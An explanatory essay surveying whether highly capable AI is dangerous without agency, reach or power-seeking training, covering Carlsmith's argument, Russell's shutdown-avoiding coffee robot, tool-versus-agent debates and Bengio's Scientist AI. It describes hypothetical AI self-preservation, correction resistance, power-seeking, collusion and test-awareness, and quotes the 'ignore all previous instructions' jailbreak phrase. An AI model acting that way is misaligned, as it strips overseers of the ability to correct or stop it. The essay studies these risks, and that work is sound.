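# Is highly capable AI dangerous without agency, deployment or training to seek power?

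## What the question asks

Writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly worried about systems that pursue goals. They usually describe a system that makes plans, acts on the world, and gathers money, computing power or influence because these help with almost any goal. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) summarize what these writers fear as "resource-acquiring, shutdown-avoiding, and correction-resisting behavior".

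Many AI systems do not fit that account. Some only compute answers, which people then act on. Some run on test machines and cannot affect anything outside them. Many were trained for purposes unrelated to power. The question is how dangerous a highly capable system is when it lacks agency, wide deployment, or any training to seek power. Researchers disagree about whether the danger comes from agency and deployment, from capability itself, or from the people who use a capable system and supply the goals it lacks.

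### The terms

*Capability* is what a system can do when someone sets it to a task and gives it suitable means. *Propensity* is what it tends to do. A system can be capable of something it has no propensity to do, just as a locksmith may be able to commit burglary but have no inclination to. *Reach* covers the tools, permissions, users and connections through which a system's outputs affect the world.

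Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, make a similar distinction. They call a system's capabilities and propensities "intrinsic" factors. The "extrinsic" factors are its deployment context (what job it does, and where), its affordances (what opportunities it has to affect the world) and its permissions (what its operators authorise it to do). The paper's practical proposals concern the extrinsic factors, because researchers do not yet understand well how capabilities and propensities contribute to a loss of control.

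*Agency* means selecting actions or outputs for their expected effects on the world, in pursuit of a goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses the similar term "agentic planning", which means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Whether a system is an agent depends on how it arrives at its output. A system that can only answer questions may still be an agent, if it picks its answers for what they will bring about. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not make a language model an agent, since it may produce the text without weighing the text's effects. A thermostat does not plan in this sense, but Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as an agentic planner, even though it plans only for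 the Go board.

A system can also be an agent even if none of its parts is one. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's job with several programs: one generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third estimates whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the work into tasks. Together the programs pursue the company's earnings, although no single program does. Determining whether an agent is present therefore requires looking at the whole system.

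*Power-seeking* is acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from shutdown. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Definitions vary widely. Stix and colleagues cite a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would count a system merely behaving contrary to its instructions. Under the definition in the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, control is lost only if people have no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues propose three grades. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

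Loss of control is also only one way AI could do great harm. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies always to assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. A model with no goals of its own could contribute to any of the last three if a person used it to pursue their own goals.

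### Three absences

The question combines three things that a system might lack: agency, broad operation in the world, and training or testing that involves acquiring power. Four invented cases show that a system can lack some of these and have others.

A protein-folding program used in one laboratory, for example, lacks agency, deployment and training to seek power. It predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, a few biologists read the result, and nobody has trained or tested it for anything to do with power.

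A question-answering chatbot with millions of users lacks only agency if it produces its text without weighing the consequences. It still has wide reach, because millions of people use its answers to make decisions, and its developer may have tested it at length for attempts to gain influence over those people.

A coding agent in a sealed test environment is the reverse. It plans, writes software, runs it and revises the plan. The testers have left an administrator's password where the agent can find it, to see whether it will take more access than its task requires. The system lacks only reach, because its machine has no outside connection and the testers wipe it every evening.

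The last hypothetical case is an agent that handles email, bookings and purchases for thousands of companies. It has agency and is widely deployed, but its developer trained it on office work and never gave it an opportunity, in training or in a test, to acquire power. The lack of that experience is probably less reassuring than what is missing in the other cases.

The phrase "trained or tested" combines two different things, since training shapes the system and testing is how people learn about it. A developer who never rewards a model for gaining power has removed one way it could develop a tendency to seek power, but there may be others. If nobody has tested for the tendency, the lack of a test isn't evidence for or against the model having it.

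Even a clean test result is limited evidence of safety. Testers can try only some inputs, and Carlsmith distinguishes a system that would not seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input from one that behaves well on the inputs it actually receives. It is also unclear what to test for. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence on AI risks in general as "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* notes that models have become better at recognising tests, and Anthropic's safety analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the model had become suspicious that it was being tested.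 Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

### The standard argument for loss of control

The usual case for expecting AI to seek power rests on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help because the system could hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. Improving itself and staying switched on would help for similar reasons. Power would therefore be useful to the system even though its goal doesn't mention power. The thesis has exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing, and several researchers have tried to prove versions of it mathematically. Bales and colleagues also report an objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that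 the relevant question is whether power would help with the goals future systems actually have, which human intentions and training methods will constrain. Every version of the thesis presupposes a system with goals.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false for particular systems. For example, an AI controlling an electricity grid might wrongly plan to supply only one of two towns, yet never consider a plan that involves gaining more control. This would be harmful but would not threaten the whole future.

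His main argument is about what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* has the meaning given above. *Strategic awareness* means that the models a system plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and he gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The short labels in the table come from Thorstad's critical paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

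| Premise | Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | APS systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that engage in it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
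| Power Seeking | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith stressed that this number was unstable, ranging from about 1% with low-end inputs to about 40% with high-end ones. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

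A system with no agency is not an APS system, however capable it is, so Possibility and Incentives can both be true without applying to it. Alignment Difficulty doesn't apply to it either, because that premise compares two sorts of planner. Power Seeking and Disempowerment are false of it, because both require something that seeks power. Only Catastrophe is unaffected, since it is a judgement about how bad permanent disempowerment would be. For the economy as a whole, Incentives is the most vulnerable premise. Carlsmith's 20% doubt about it comes mainly from the possibility that businesses will get by with specialised systems that do not plan in this sense.

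If a premise of the argument fails for non-agents, the argument gives no reason to expect a catastrophe from them, but that doesn't show they are safe. Carlsmith says that his total excludes scenarios that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, including ones in which AI gives the wrong people power. He also accepts that systems that don't meet the APS definition might still seek power.

He does offer a separate reason to worry less about systems that do not seek power. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it. Likewise, an AI system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not fight to keep that power when people intervene. This is a strong reason to worry less about software escaping its makers' control. It is a weaker reason when people deliberately keep a harmful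 system running, or when the damage happens before anyone can respond.

The size of the harm also matters. A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of a civilization. An *existential catastrophe* is one from which humanity could never recover; Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The $1 trillion in the table falls well short of both. It is roughly the damage done by six Hurricane Katrinas, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. He gives only a 40% chance that damage on the scale of $1 trillion would lead to permanent disempowerment. It is easier to explain why humanity would never recover if an intelligent adversary is working against the recovery, so one can consistently think that non-agentic AI might contribute to a catastrophe and doubt that it would lead to an existential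 one.

### What power-seeking requires

In February 2025 Carlsmith returned to the subject in an essay series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He conceded that some of his earlier work had been too vague about instrumental convergence. A system may have *some* incentive to seek power but stronger reasons not to. He set out three groups of prerequisites for "rogue" behaviour, meaning seeking power in problematic and unintended ways.

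The agency prerequisites concern planning. The system must be able to search over plans, choose among them by some criteria and carry them out. Planning must also drive its behaviour in the case at hand, since a system that can plan may not always do so. Its search must include a rogue plan, and its later behaviour must be coherent enough to finish what it started.

The motivation prerequisites require that some part of the system's motivation aim at outcomes in the world, over a period long enough both to gain power and to use it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the same analysis, gives the example of a system that has five minutes to fetch coffee. If the system cannot take over the world in five minutes, trying to do so would not help it fetch the coffee.

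The AI's incentives must also make going rogue more attractive overall than its best alternative. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of success and a life on the run if it works. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money under those circumstances, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. An AI system's choice depends on the same kinds of factors.

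Carlsmith expects the agency and motivation prerequisites, or something close to them, to hold by default, because companies want assistants that can run long projects on their own. He thinks existing agents already meet several of them, at least in weak form. He is much less sure about the incentive prerequisites. Classic arguments often assumed a system that could take over the world so easily, and in so many ways, that the risk of failure and any scruples about method would hardly affect its decision. Both matter a great deal if takeover is difficult. He also thinks people can probably get much useful intellectual work from systems that do not meet the prerequisites.

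The three absences affect the prerequisites on this list to very different degrees. A system without agency fails the agency prerequisites, so it cannot go rogue in Carlsmith's sense. A system without reach may still plan, but it has fewer ways to go rogue and worse odds of success, so its incentive weakens by an amount that depends on how well it is confined. Leaving out training to seek power removes none of the prerequisites, because in Carlsmith's account a system seeks power as a means to ordinary goals. He sets aside as a different problem the case where training leads a system to value power for its own sake.

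## The view that danger comes from agency and reach, not capability

If a system seeks power only when it plans, cares about outcomes and sees an opportunity, it could become far more capable without becoming much more dangerous. Several writers have defended versions of this claim, but they disagree about what keeps a capable system safe. Holden Karnofsky argued that software should report the best action and leave people to carry it out. Eric Drexler would give systems tasks with limits, while Yann LeCun points to the absence of any built-in wish to dominate. Anthony Aguirre thinks the danger comes from a particular combination of properties. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it depends on how much people let a system control.

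### Tools that report and agents that act

People kept asking GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to assess the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it a goal compatible with human values. Karnofsky (2012), who helped run GiveWell, declined to recommend the institute in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built such an AI, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that its goal was safe, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct course. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer way to use a very intelligent machine.

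Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores many routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. Google Maps is much better than Karnofsky at planning routes, but it has no reason to trick him, because it isn't trying to get him to take the route.

Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as one between two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A *tool* then reports that action, with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well, while an *agent* carries it out. Programmers can choose which kind to build wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, which Karnofsky thought was possible with nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson, for instance,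 had competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

Karnofsky distinguished this kind of tool from the oracles that other writers had discussed. They usually imagined an oracle as an agent with its own goals, which its makers hoped to keep confined. A tool in Karnofsky's sense has no goals, so if it misunderstood a question and ranked the wrong option first, it would be making an error rather than trying to deceive.

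*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, includes Karnofsky's answers to several objections he had already heard. One was that a tool would have to gather data to score its options, which is something agents do. He replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. Another was that powerful AI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that this would produce an agent. He thought a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool.

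The argument is strongest when people can judge the answer for themselves. A driver knows what matters about a route and can see most of it on the map, but someone who asks for a plan to reform an economy has to trust the program's summary of what the plan would do. For this reason, Stuart Armstrong thought in *Tools versus agents* that a superintelligent tool would be only slightly safer than an agent.

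### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied a similar idea to the whole AI industry. He observed that AI mostly reaches people as services, such as translation, image recognition and search. If developers keep adding services, including one that develops new services, the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. He called this "comprehensive AI services". No single system in the collection would need broad goals of its own.

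Drexler thought AI would improve through the automation of research and development, whereas writers on AI risk had often imagined a single program improving its own code until it far exceeded its makers. He reasoned that as AI gradually automates human tasks, it will also automate the parts of AI research that people still do. That could make progress very fast without any product modifying itself. Just as a car doesn't need to contain a car factory, a translation system doesn't need to contain the machinery for building translation systems.

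Translation is also his main example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. The system takes in one text and puts out another, and then the task is over. Deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would make its translations better. But if developers train it for quality and efficiency, it will spend all its computation on using that knowledge to translate, because any other computation would be wasted.

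Drexler accepts instrumental convergence, but only for goals that concern the future and have no natural limit. Even a goal with a narrow subject can be unlimited. He recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the goal of playing the best possible chess could be served by turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery. Choosing a good move within three minutes on one computer is a limited goal, like Carlsmith's five-minute coffee errand, and most practical tasks also come with a deadline and a budget. Drexler also cites the *orthogonality thesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Writers usually cite it to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals, but Drexler points out that such a machine could equally have a limited one.

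He also responds to the worry about misleading advice. Training an adviser on how things turn out after it speaks would reward it for persuading its clients. Developers could instead train it to estimate how each option would turn out *if the client chose it*. Such an adviser isn't rewarded when clients accept its advice, so the training gives it no reason to manipulate anyone.

A large project would need many services working together, and they might collude against the people they serve. Drexler thinks designers can prevent this fairly easily. Some systems would propose plans and others, with different training and information, would criticise them, so that a single honest critic could expose a deception. Designers could also use fixed copies with no memory of earlier tasks, which would make it hard for the systems to develop an understanding with each other. Drexler argues from design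 principles and did not report any experiments that tested the argument.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with predicting, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet truly powerful AI as a set of services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that systems built from many components have become dominant and that "agentic" products mostly organise work on particular tasks. However, a commenter on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 discussion, thought AI development was heading by default towards the sort of agents the Singularity Institute had worried about. Both descriptions can fit the same product. A program that spends a day fixing a company's software is an agent because it plans and acts, and a service because it has a defined task and a budget. Drexler's case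 for safety depends on the limits of the task, so it can still hold for agents, but only if people keep those limits in place.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 *Scientific American* article, that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate. People confuse the two, they argued, because they go together in humans. Humans evolved in competition with each other, and dominance helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. AI systems have no such history.

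Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in a public discussion on Facebook that a machine needs no such drive. He described a model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, but the robot has a button that would disable the person first. Suppose fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1, and the chance that the person switches the robot off before it succeeds is *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it will press the button whenever *p* is greater than zero, without any hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

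LeCun did not dispute the calculation. He answered that the robot's interest in staying on would end once it had delivered the coffee, and that nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an objective with no safeguards. He added that designers could put new terms in the objective if the machine behaved badly. In Russell's model, a safeguard could be a penalty *c* for pressing the button, which would lower the reward for pressing it to 1 − *c*. The robot would then leave the person alone as long as *c* was larger than *p*. This works for the model's one button, but in the real world there are many ways to stop somebody from interfering, and designers would have to anticipate them or rely on correcting the machine later. A machine that gains by avoiding shutdown may gain by avoiding correction too, so LeCun's plan to fix the objective afterwards assumes that the machine will allow correction,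 which is part of what Russell was questioning.

Russell's argument assumes that the machine has a goal. The robot presses the button because it compares two possible futures, which it values at 1 and 1 − *p*. A system that turns one sentence into another without ranking futures makes no such comparison, so the chance of a shutdown does not enter its calculation. Russell shows why it is dangerous to give a capable machine a goal and let it choose the means, but not that every capable machine has a goal. Some researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, have therefore tried to design capable systems without goals.

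Drexler developed LeCun's point about evolution in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. Evolution selected whole organisms for survival, whereas AI developers adjust a model's parameters to make it better at tasks, not to help it survive. He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which breeders selected for usefulness to people, often making them less able to survive in the wild.

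Drexler allows that AI systems could acquire a drive for survival in some other way. Language models learn from text by people who wanted to live and often wanted power, and the models can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, can also produce goal-directed behaviour. Drexler thinks these risks depend on particular design choices, which developers can change.

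He adds that the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks capability is dangerous in itself. They have to show that *all* sufficiently capable systems become dangerous agents, whereas he has to show only that *some* designs avoid this. That is a fair answer to the claim that capability always brings danger, but it does much less to establish how large the risk is, because a safe design helps only if people choose to build it.

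### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, attributes the danger of AI to a combination of properties rather than to any one of them. In *Keep the Future Human*, he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He says this combination makes humans unusually effective, and that a system with high enough levels of all three could replace people altogether. He wants governments to prevent anyone from building such a system.

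Many systems have only two of the three properties. A program that flies racing drones better than human pilots is competent and autonomous, but it can only race drones. A chatbot that answers expert questions in law, medicine and physics is competent and general, but it responds only when asked and leaves the user to act. An office assistant that handles many kinds of errands unsupervised, and does the difficult ones badly, is autonomous and general but not very competent.

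Adding the missing property would matter in each case. Aguirre notes that a chess program may surprise its makers with a move, but it will still only play chess. Developers of a general system can't fully predict even what kinds of things it will do. A person who stands between the system and the world can catch some of these surprises. Autonomy removes that person, and intelligence makes the system's actions more effective. Carlsmith's argument also concerns a combination of properties, but he requires awareness of how power works where Aguirre requires generality.

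Aguirre recommends building "Tool AI" instead. He defines this as a combination of narrow AI, general-purpose AI at roughly the level of an average person, and guaranteed control. His tools may therefore be superhuman at particular tasks, but a general system of unlimited ability does not qualify just because it lacks autonomy. He also wants hard caps on the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, partly to stop systems from becoming too powerful. Capability worries him more than it worries Karnofsky or LeCun. He would hold developers strictly liable, even without negligence, for harm from systems that combine all three properties, and give some legal protection to developers of more limited ones.

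### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they do not ask for a limit. But they deny that greater capability automatically brings power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI system's power also depends heavily on its reach. A program that could run a power station very well has no power over the station until somebody connects it to the controls.

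Narayanan and Kapoor describe a two-step path to disaster in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that power then leads to a loss of control. They say people who worry about superintelligence have largely given up on stopping the first step, and so try to make sure that very powerful systems will have good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from becoming so powerful. They recommend methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as giving a program only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong.

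Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to prevent much of the danger. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips takes over the world to make more. They reply that nobody would put a system in charge of important work until it had shown, in less important jobs, that it could interpret instructions sensibly. They also observe that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The example partly counts against them, because hospitals were already using the tool when researchers discovered how badly it performed.

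The argument is weakest where a system could gain power that nobody chose to give it. Withholding formal permission protects people much less if the system can talk an administrator into sharing a password or break into the computer that holds it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by predicting that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That is a prediction about how capable AI will become, so their case still depends partly on capability. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and armed forces facing a rival may be among the organisations most willing to hand over control quickly.

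### What they concede

Most of these writers accept that people will misuse capable systems. Drexler says advanced services could help bad actors in ways nobody has yet imagined, and he hopes other services will help to detect and defend against them. Aguirre thinks even controllable tools will be highly disruptive, but says these are risks "we can govern, like those of other powerful technologies". Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by changing the model, because whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. An email that urges someone to click a link might be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and where the link goes. They would put the main defences elsewhere, for example in email filters and web browsers.

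Systems can also do harm by giving people what they want, which is Drexler's main worry in *The Resource Frame*. He says social media algorithms that maximise engagement have produced addiction and polarisation, even though they have no goals beyond those their designers set. He thinks more capable systems could please people in ways that gradually damage their judgement and values.

Drexler also concedes that somebody will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, because many people want to, and that advanced services would make it easier. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. A group of connected services might behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and people might deliberately build systems to pursue open-ended goals such as making as much money as possible. He hopes the world will already have superhuman services by then and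 can use them to control such agents. Karnofsky had similarly allowed in 2012 that programmers might release agents to gain power over their rivals. He argued that the right response would be security measures to stop them, since people that reckless would not bother with the institute's theories of safe goals. The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doubts that tools would remain tools even without such recklessness, because agents would be more useful.

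By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about part of this. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He had also been counting on tools being transparent, but deep learning seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program had reached its answer. He was less sure that his distinction between tools and agents mattered, because AI researchers who criticised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did not use it. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but he now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

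## Scientist AI: a design for capability without goals

Karnofsky's doubts about tools in 2016 were practical. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has since led an attempt to work out in detail how to train a capable tool that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. Bengio then founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a formal argument that the system's central component, the Predictor, would probably be safe.

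### Which parts of agency to remove

The 2025 paper divides agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, and affordances are close to *reach*. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a program that learns to label photographs as accurately as possible is not. Its makers would give it a slight preference, though, if they made one label count double.

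Bengio and colleagues claim that most kinds of loss of control require a system to have all three, so removing any one would prevent them. Because each is a matter of degree, they would restrict two as a precaution. Scientist AI would have no goals and would output only probabilities. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the aim as a highly intelligent system that cannot hold or pursue goals of its own.

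By this definition, a language model that has only learned to predict text has no goals either. Bengio and colleagues still consider it an unsafe starting point because, as Drexler also noted, it can reproduce the motives of the people who wrote the text. Companies then usually train the model further on what human raters like, which rewards answers for their effect on the rater.

### Recording who said what

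Scientist AI would therefore learn from rewritten data. In a step called *contextualization*, software would turn most sentences into records that someone made a statement at a certain time and place. In the 2026 paper's example, a Flat Earth Society page states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset would record that the society stated this in 2025, which is true even though the statement is false. Only direct measurements, computation results and proven statements would enter the dataset as facts.

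A language model that trains on the original sentence learns to continue it as a believer might. The Predictor would instead have to explain why somebody wrote it. The writer may have been right, mistaken or trying to sell something. A character's plea not to be switched off would likewise be evidence about the character or the author, and the Predictor would have no reason to imitate it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* suggests that this would also weaken the common trick of typing "ignore all previous instructions" to get round a model's safeguards. The Predictor would treat those words as something a person wrote, because nobody had trained it to follow instructions.

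Most text outside mathematics and formal science consists of claims, so the Predictor might learn only what people *say* about a subject. To prevent this, the design requires the system to consider "X is true" as one possible cause whenever somebody claims X. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because one fact can explain many claims, by different people in different languages, more simply than a separate story about each speaker. They present this as an assumption that needs testing. They specify what contextualization must achieve but have not supplied a finished method for it.

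### What the Predictor learns to estimate

A user gives the Predictor a statement and gets back the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Training pushes these answers towards a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability obtained by combining an initial estimate with the evidence.

A claim can be used as evidence without being assumed true. Suppose that half of all new drugs are safe, and that companies announce that their drug is safe for 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones. Out of 200 new drugs, 95 safe ones and 60 unsafe ones would be announced as safe, so an announcement raises the probability that a drug is safe from 50% to 95/155, or about 61%. If an independent laboratory then finds no serious side effects, as it would for 90% of safe drugs and 20% of unsafe ones, the probability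 rises to about 88%.

Scientist AI would apply the same method to whole theories of how the world works. It would initially favour short theories, halving a theory's starting probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. Evidence would then raise or lower each theory's probability, and the Predictor would average over all the theories, weighted by those probabilities. If two theories are equally probable and only one implies that a chemical is poisonous, the Predictor should give about a 50% chance that it is. A model trained in the ordinary way might settle on either theory and answer confidently.

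Nobody can calculate this average exactly because there are too many theories. A neural network would learn to approximate it, and its training loss would measure how far its answers were from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would bring the network closer to the posterior, so the system would become more trustworthy as it became more capable.

They call such a predictor "honest", meaning that the effects of an answer have no influence on what the answer is. An honest predictor can still be badly wrong if its data are poor or its starting assumptions are mistaken.

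The network's immediate answer is like a hunch. For harder questions, a second component called the *Explainer* proposes intermediate statements that bear on the answer, as a sketch of a proof can make someone more confident in a theorem. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages the results over several sets of statements. People can read these statements, which partly addresses Karnofsky's worry about transparency. But the network may also contain knowledge that it cannot express in words. Extracting that knowledge is a problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved.

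### Training without regard to consequences

A predictor could still develop goals if its training rewarded it for the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. *Consequence-invariant* training is meant to remove this incentive. Training may depend on a fixed dataset and on the starting assumptions, but not on the effects of the system's answers. This rules out rewarding the Predictor for pleasing users, as well as comparing several saved versions of the network after release and keeping the one whose answers turned out best.

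The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can correct it if it underestimates the chance that a published forecast would start a bank run, but must never reward or penalise it for *causing* one.

Developers may add events after release to a later version's dataset as ordinary records, but they must not use those events to choose which predictor to keep. A business would find this difficult, because customers will prefer some versions, and a company would normally build more of what its customers like.

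The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical definition. Suppose the starting assumptions do not distinguish two possible futures, perhaps because they differ only in how some coins will land. Training must then treat predictors the same way when those futures are swapped. This symmetry rules out only some kinds of steering. In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor with the required symmetry could not steer the number to 5 from both sides, because it would pull equally towards −5. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues add that the symmetry is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that they have not fully worked out how it relates to the informal rule.

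### The guardrail

A predictor with no goals would still answer a poisoner's question accurately. Scientist AI therefore has a guardrail in its *scaffold*, the ordinary software around the Predictor. In an example from LawZero, a user enters the statement that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns this a probability of 55%. Before releasing that figure, the scaffold uses the Predictor again to estimate the probability of a harm specified by the designers, both if the user receives the answer and if the user does not. Releasing the answer has a 30% chance of causing the harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

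The formal version of the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would multiply the odds of the harm by a set factor. An increase from one in a million to one in 100,000 therefore counts about as much as an increase from 1% to 9%, which makes the guardrail sensitive to small risks of very bad outcomes.

The rule relies on saying nothing being safe, which may be false if a doctor needs to know a dose in an emergency. It also applies to one answer at a time, so many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues assume that the total risk would stay within a set limit if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, and they say anyone who deploys the system must check this.

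More fundamentally, the guardrail depends on the Predictor's own estimates, so a bad enough predictor could defeat it by rating dangerous answers as safe. The formal argument is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

### The safety bound

The 2026 paper calls a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with a system that never answers. Training starts from a network with random settings, and chance also affects what happens next, so the same procedure could produce many different predictors. The main theorem limits the probability that it produces a dangerous one:

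P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The paper defines the two quantities by sorting possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. *R_shell* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks with random settings. *C_bad* is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share of a band. Networks in the same band are about equally close to the posterior, so C_bad excludes changes in danger that come only from a change in accuracy.

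The proof is short. At any point in training, the network is in some band, and in every band the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad times R_shell. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it has the same upper limit.

Suppose, for illustration, that no band has more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and that training can make that share up to a thousand times larger. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could make the share a billion times larger, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability is greater than 1. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so it is reassuring only if there are separate reasons to think that the product of the share and the multiplier is small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice.

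They also offer a simpler argument that does not need C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor would come very close to the posterior, so the whole system would be about as safe as the posterior behind the same guardrail. But no real system will reach this limit, and the argument does not rule out a dangerous predictor earlier in training.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The case for a small R_shell is that the harms in question would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with the Predictor as its guardrail. To let this happen, the Predictor might have to make 100 mistaken safety judgements about each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

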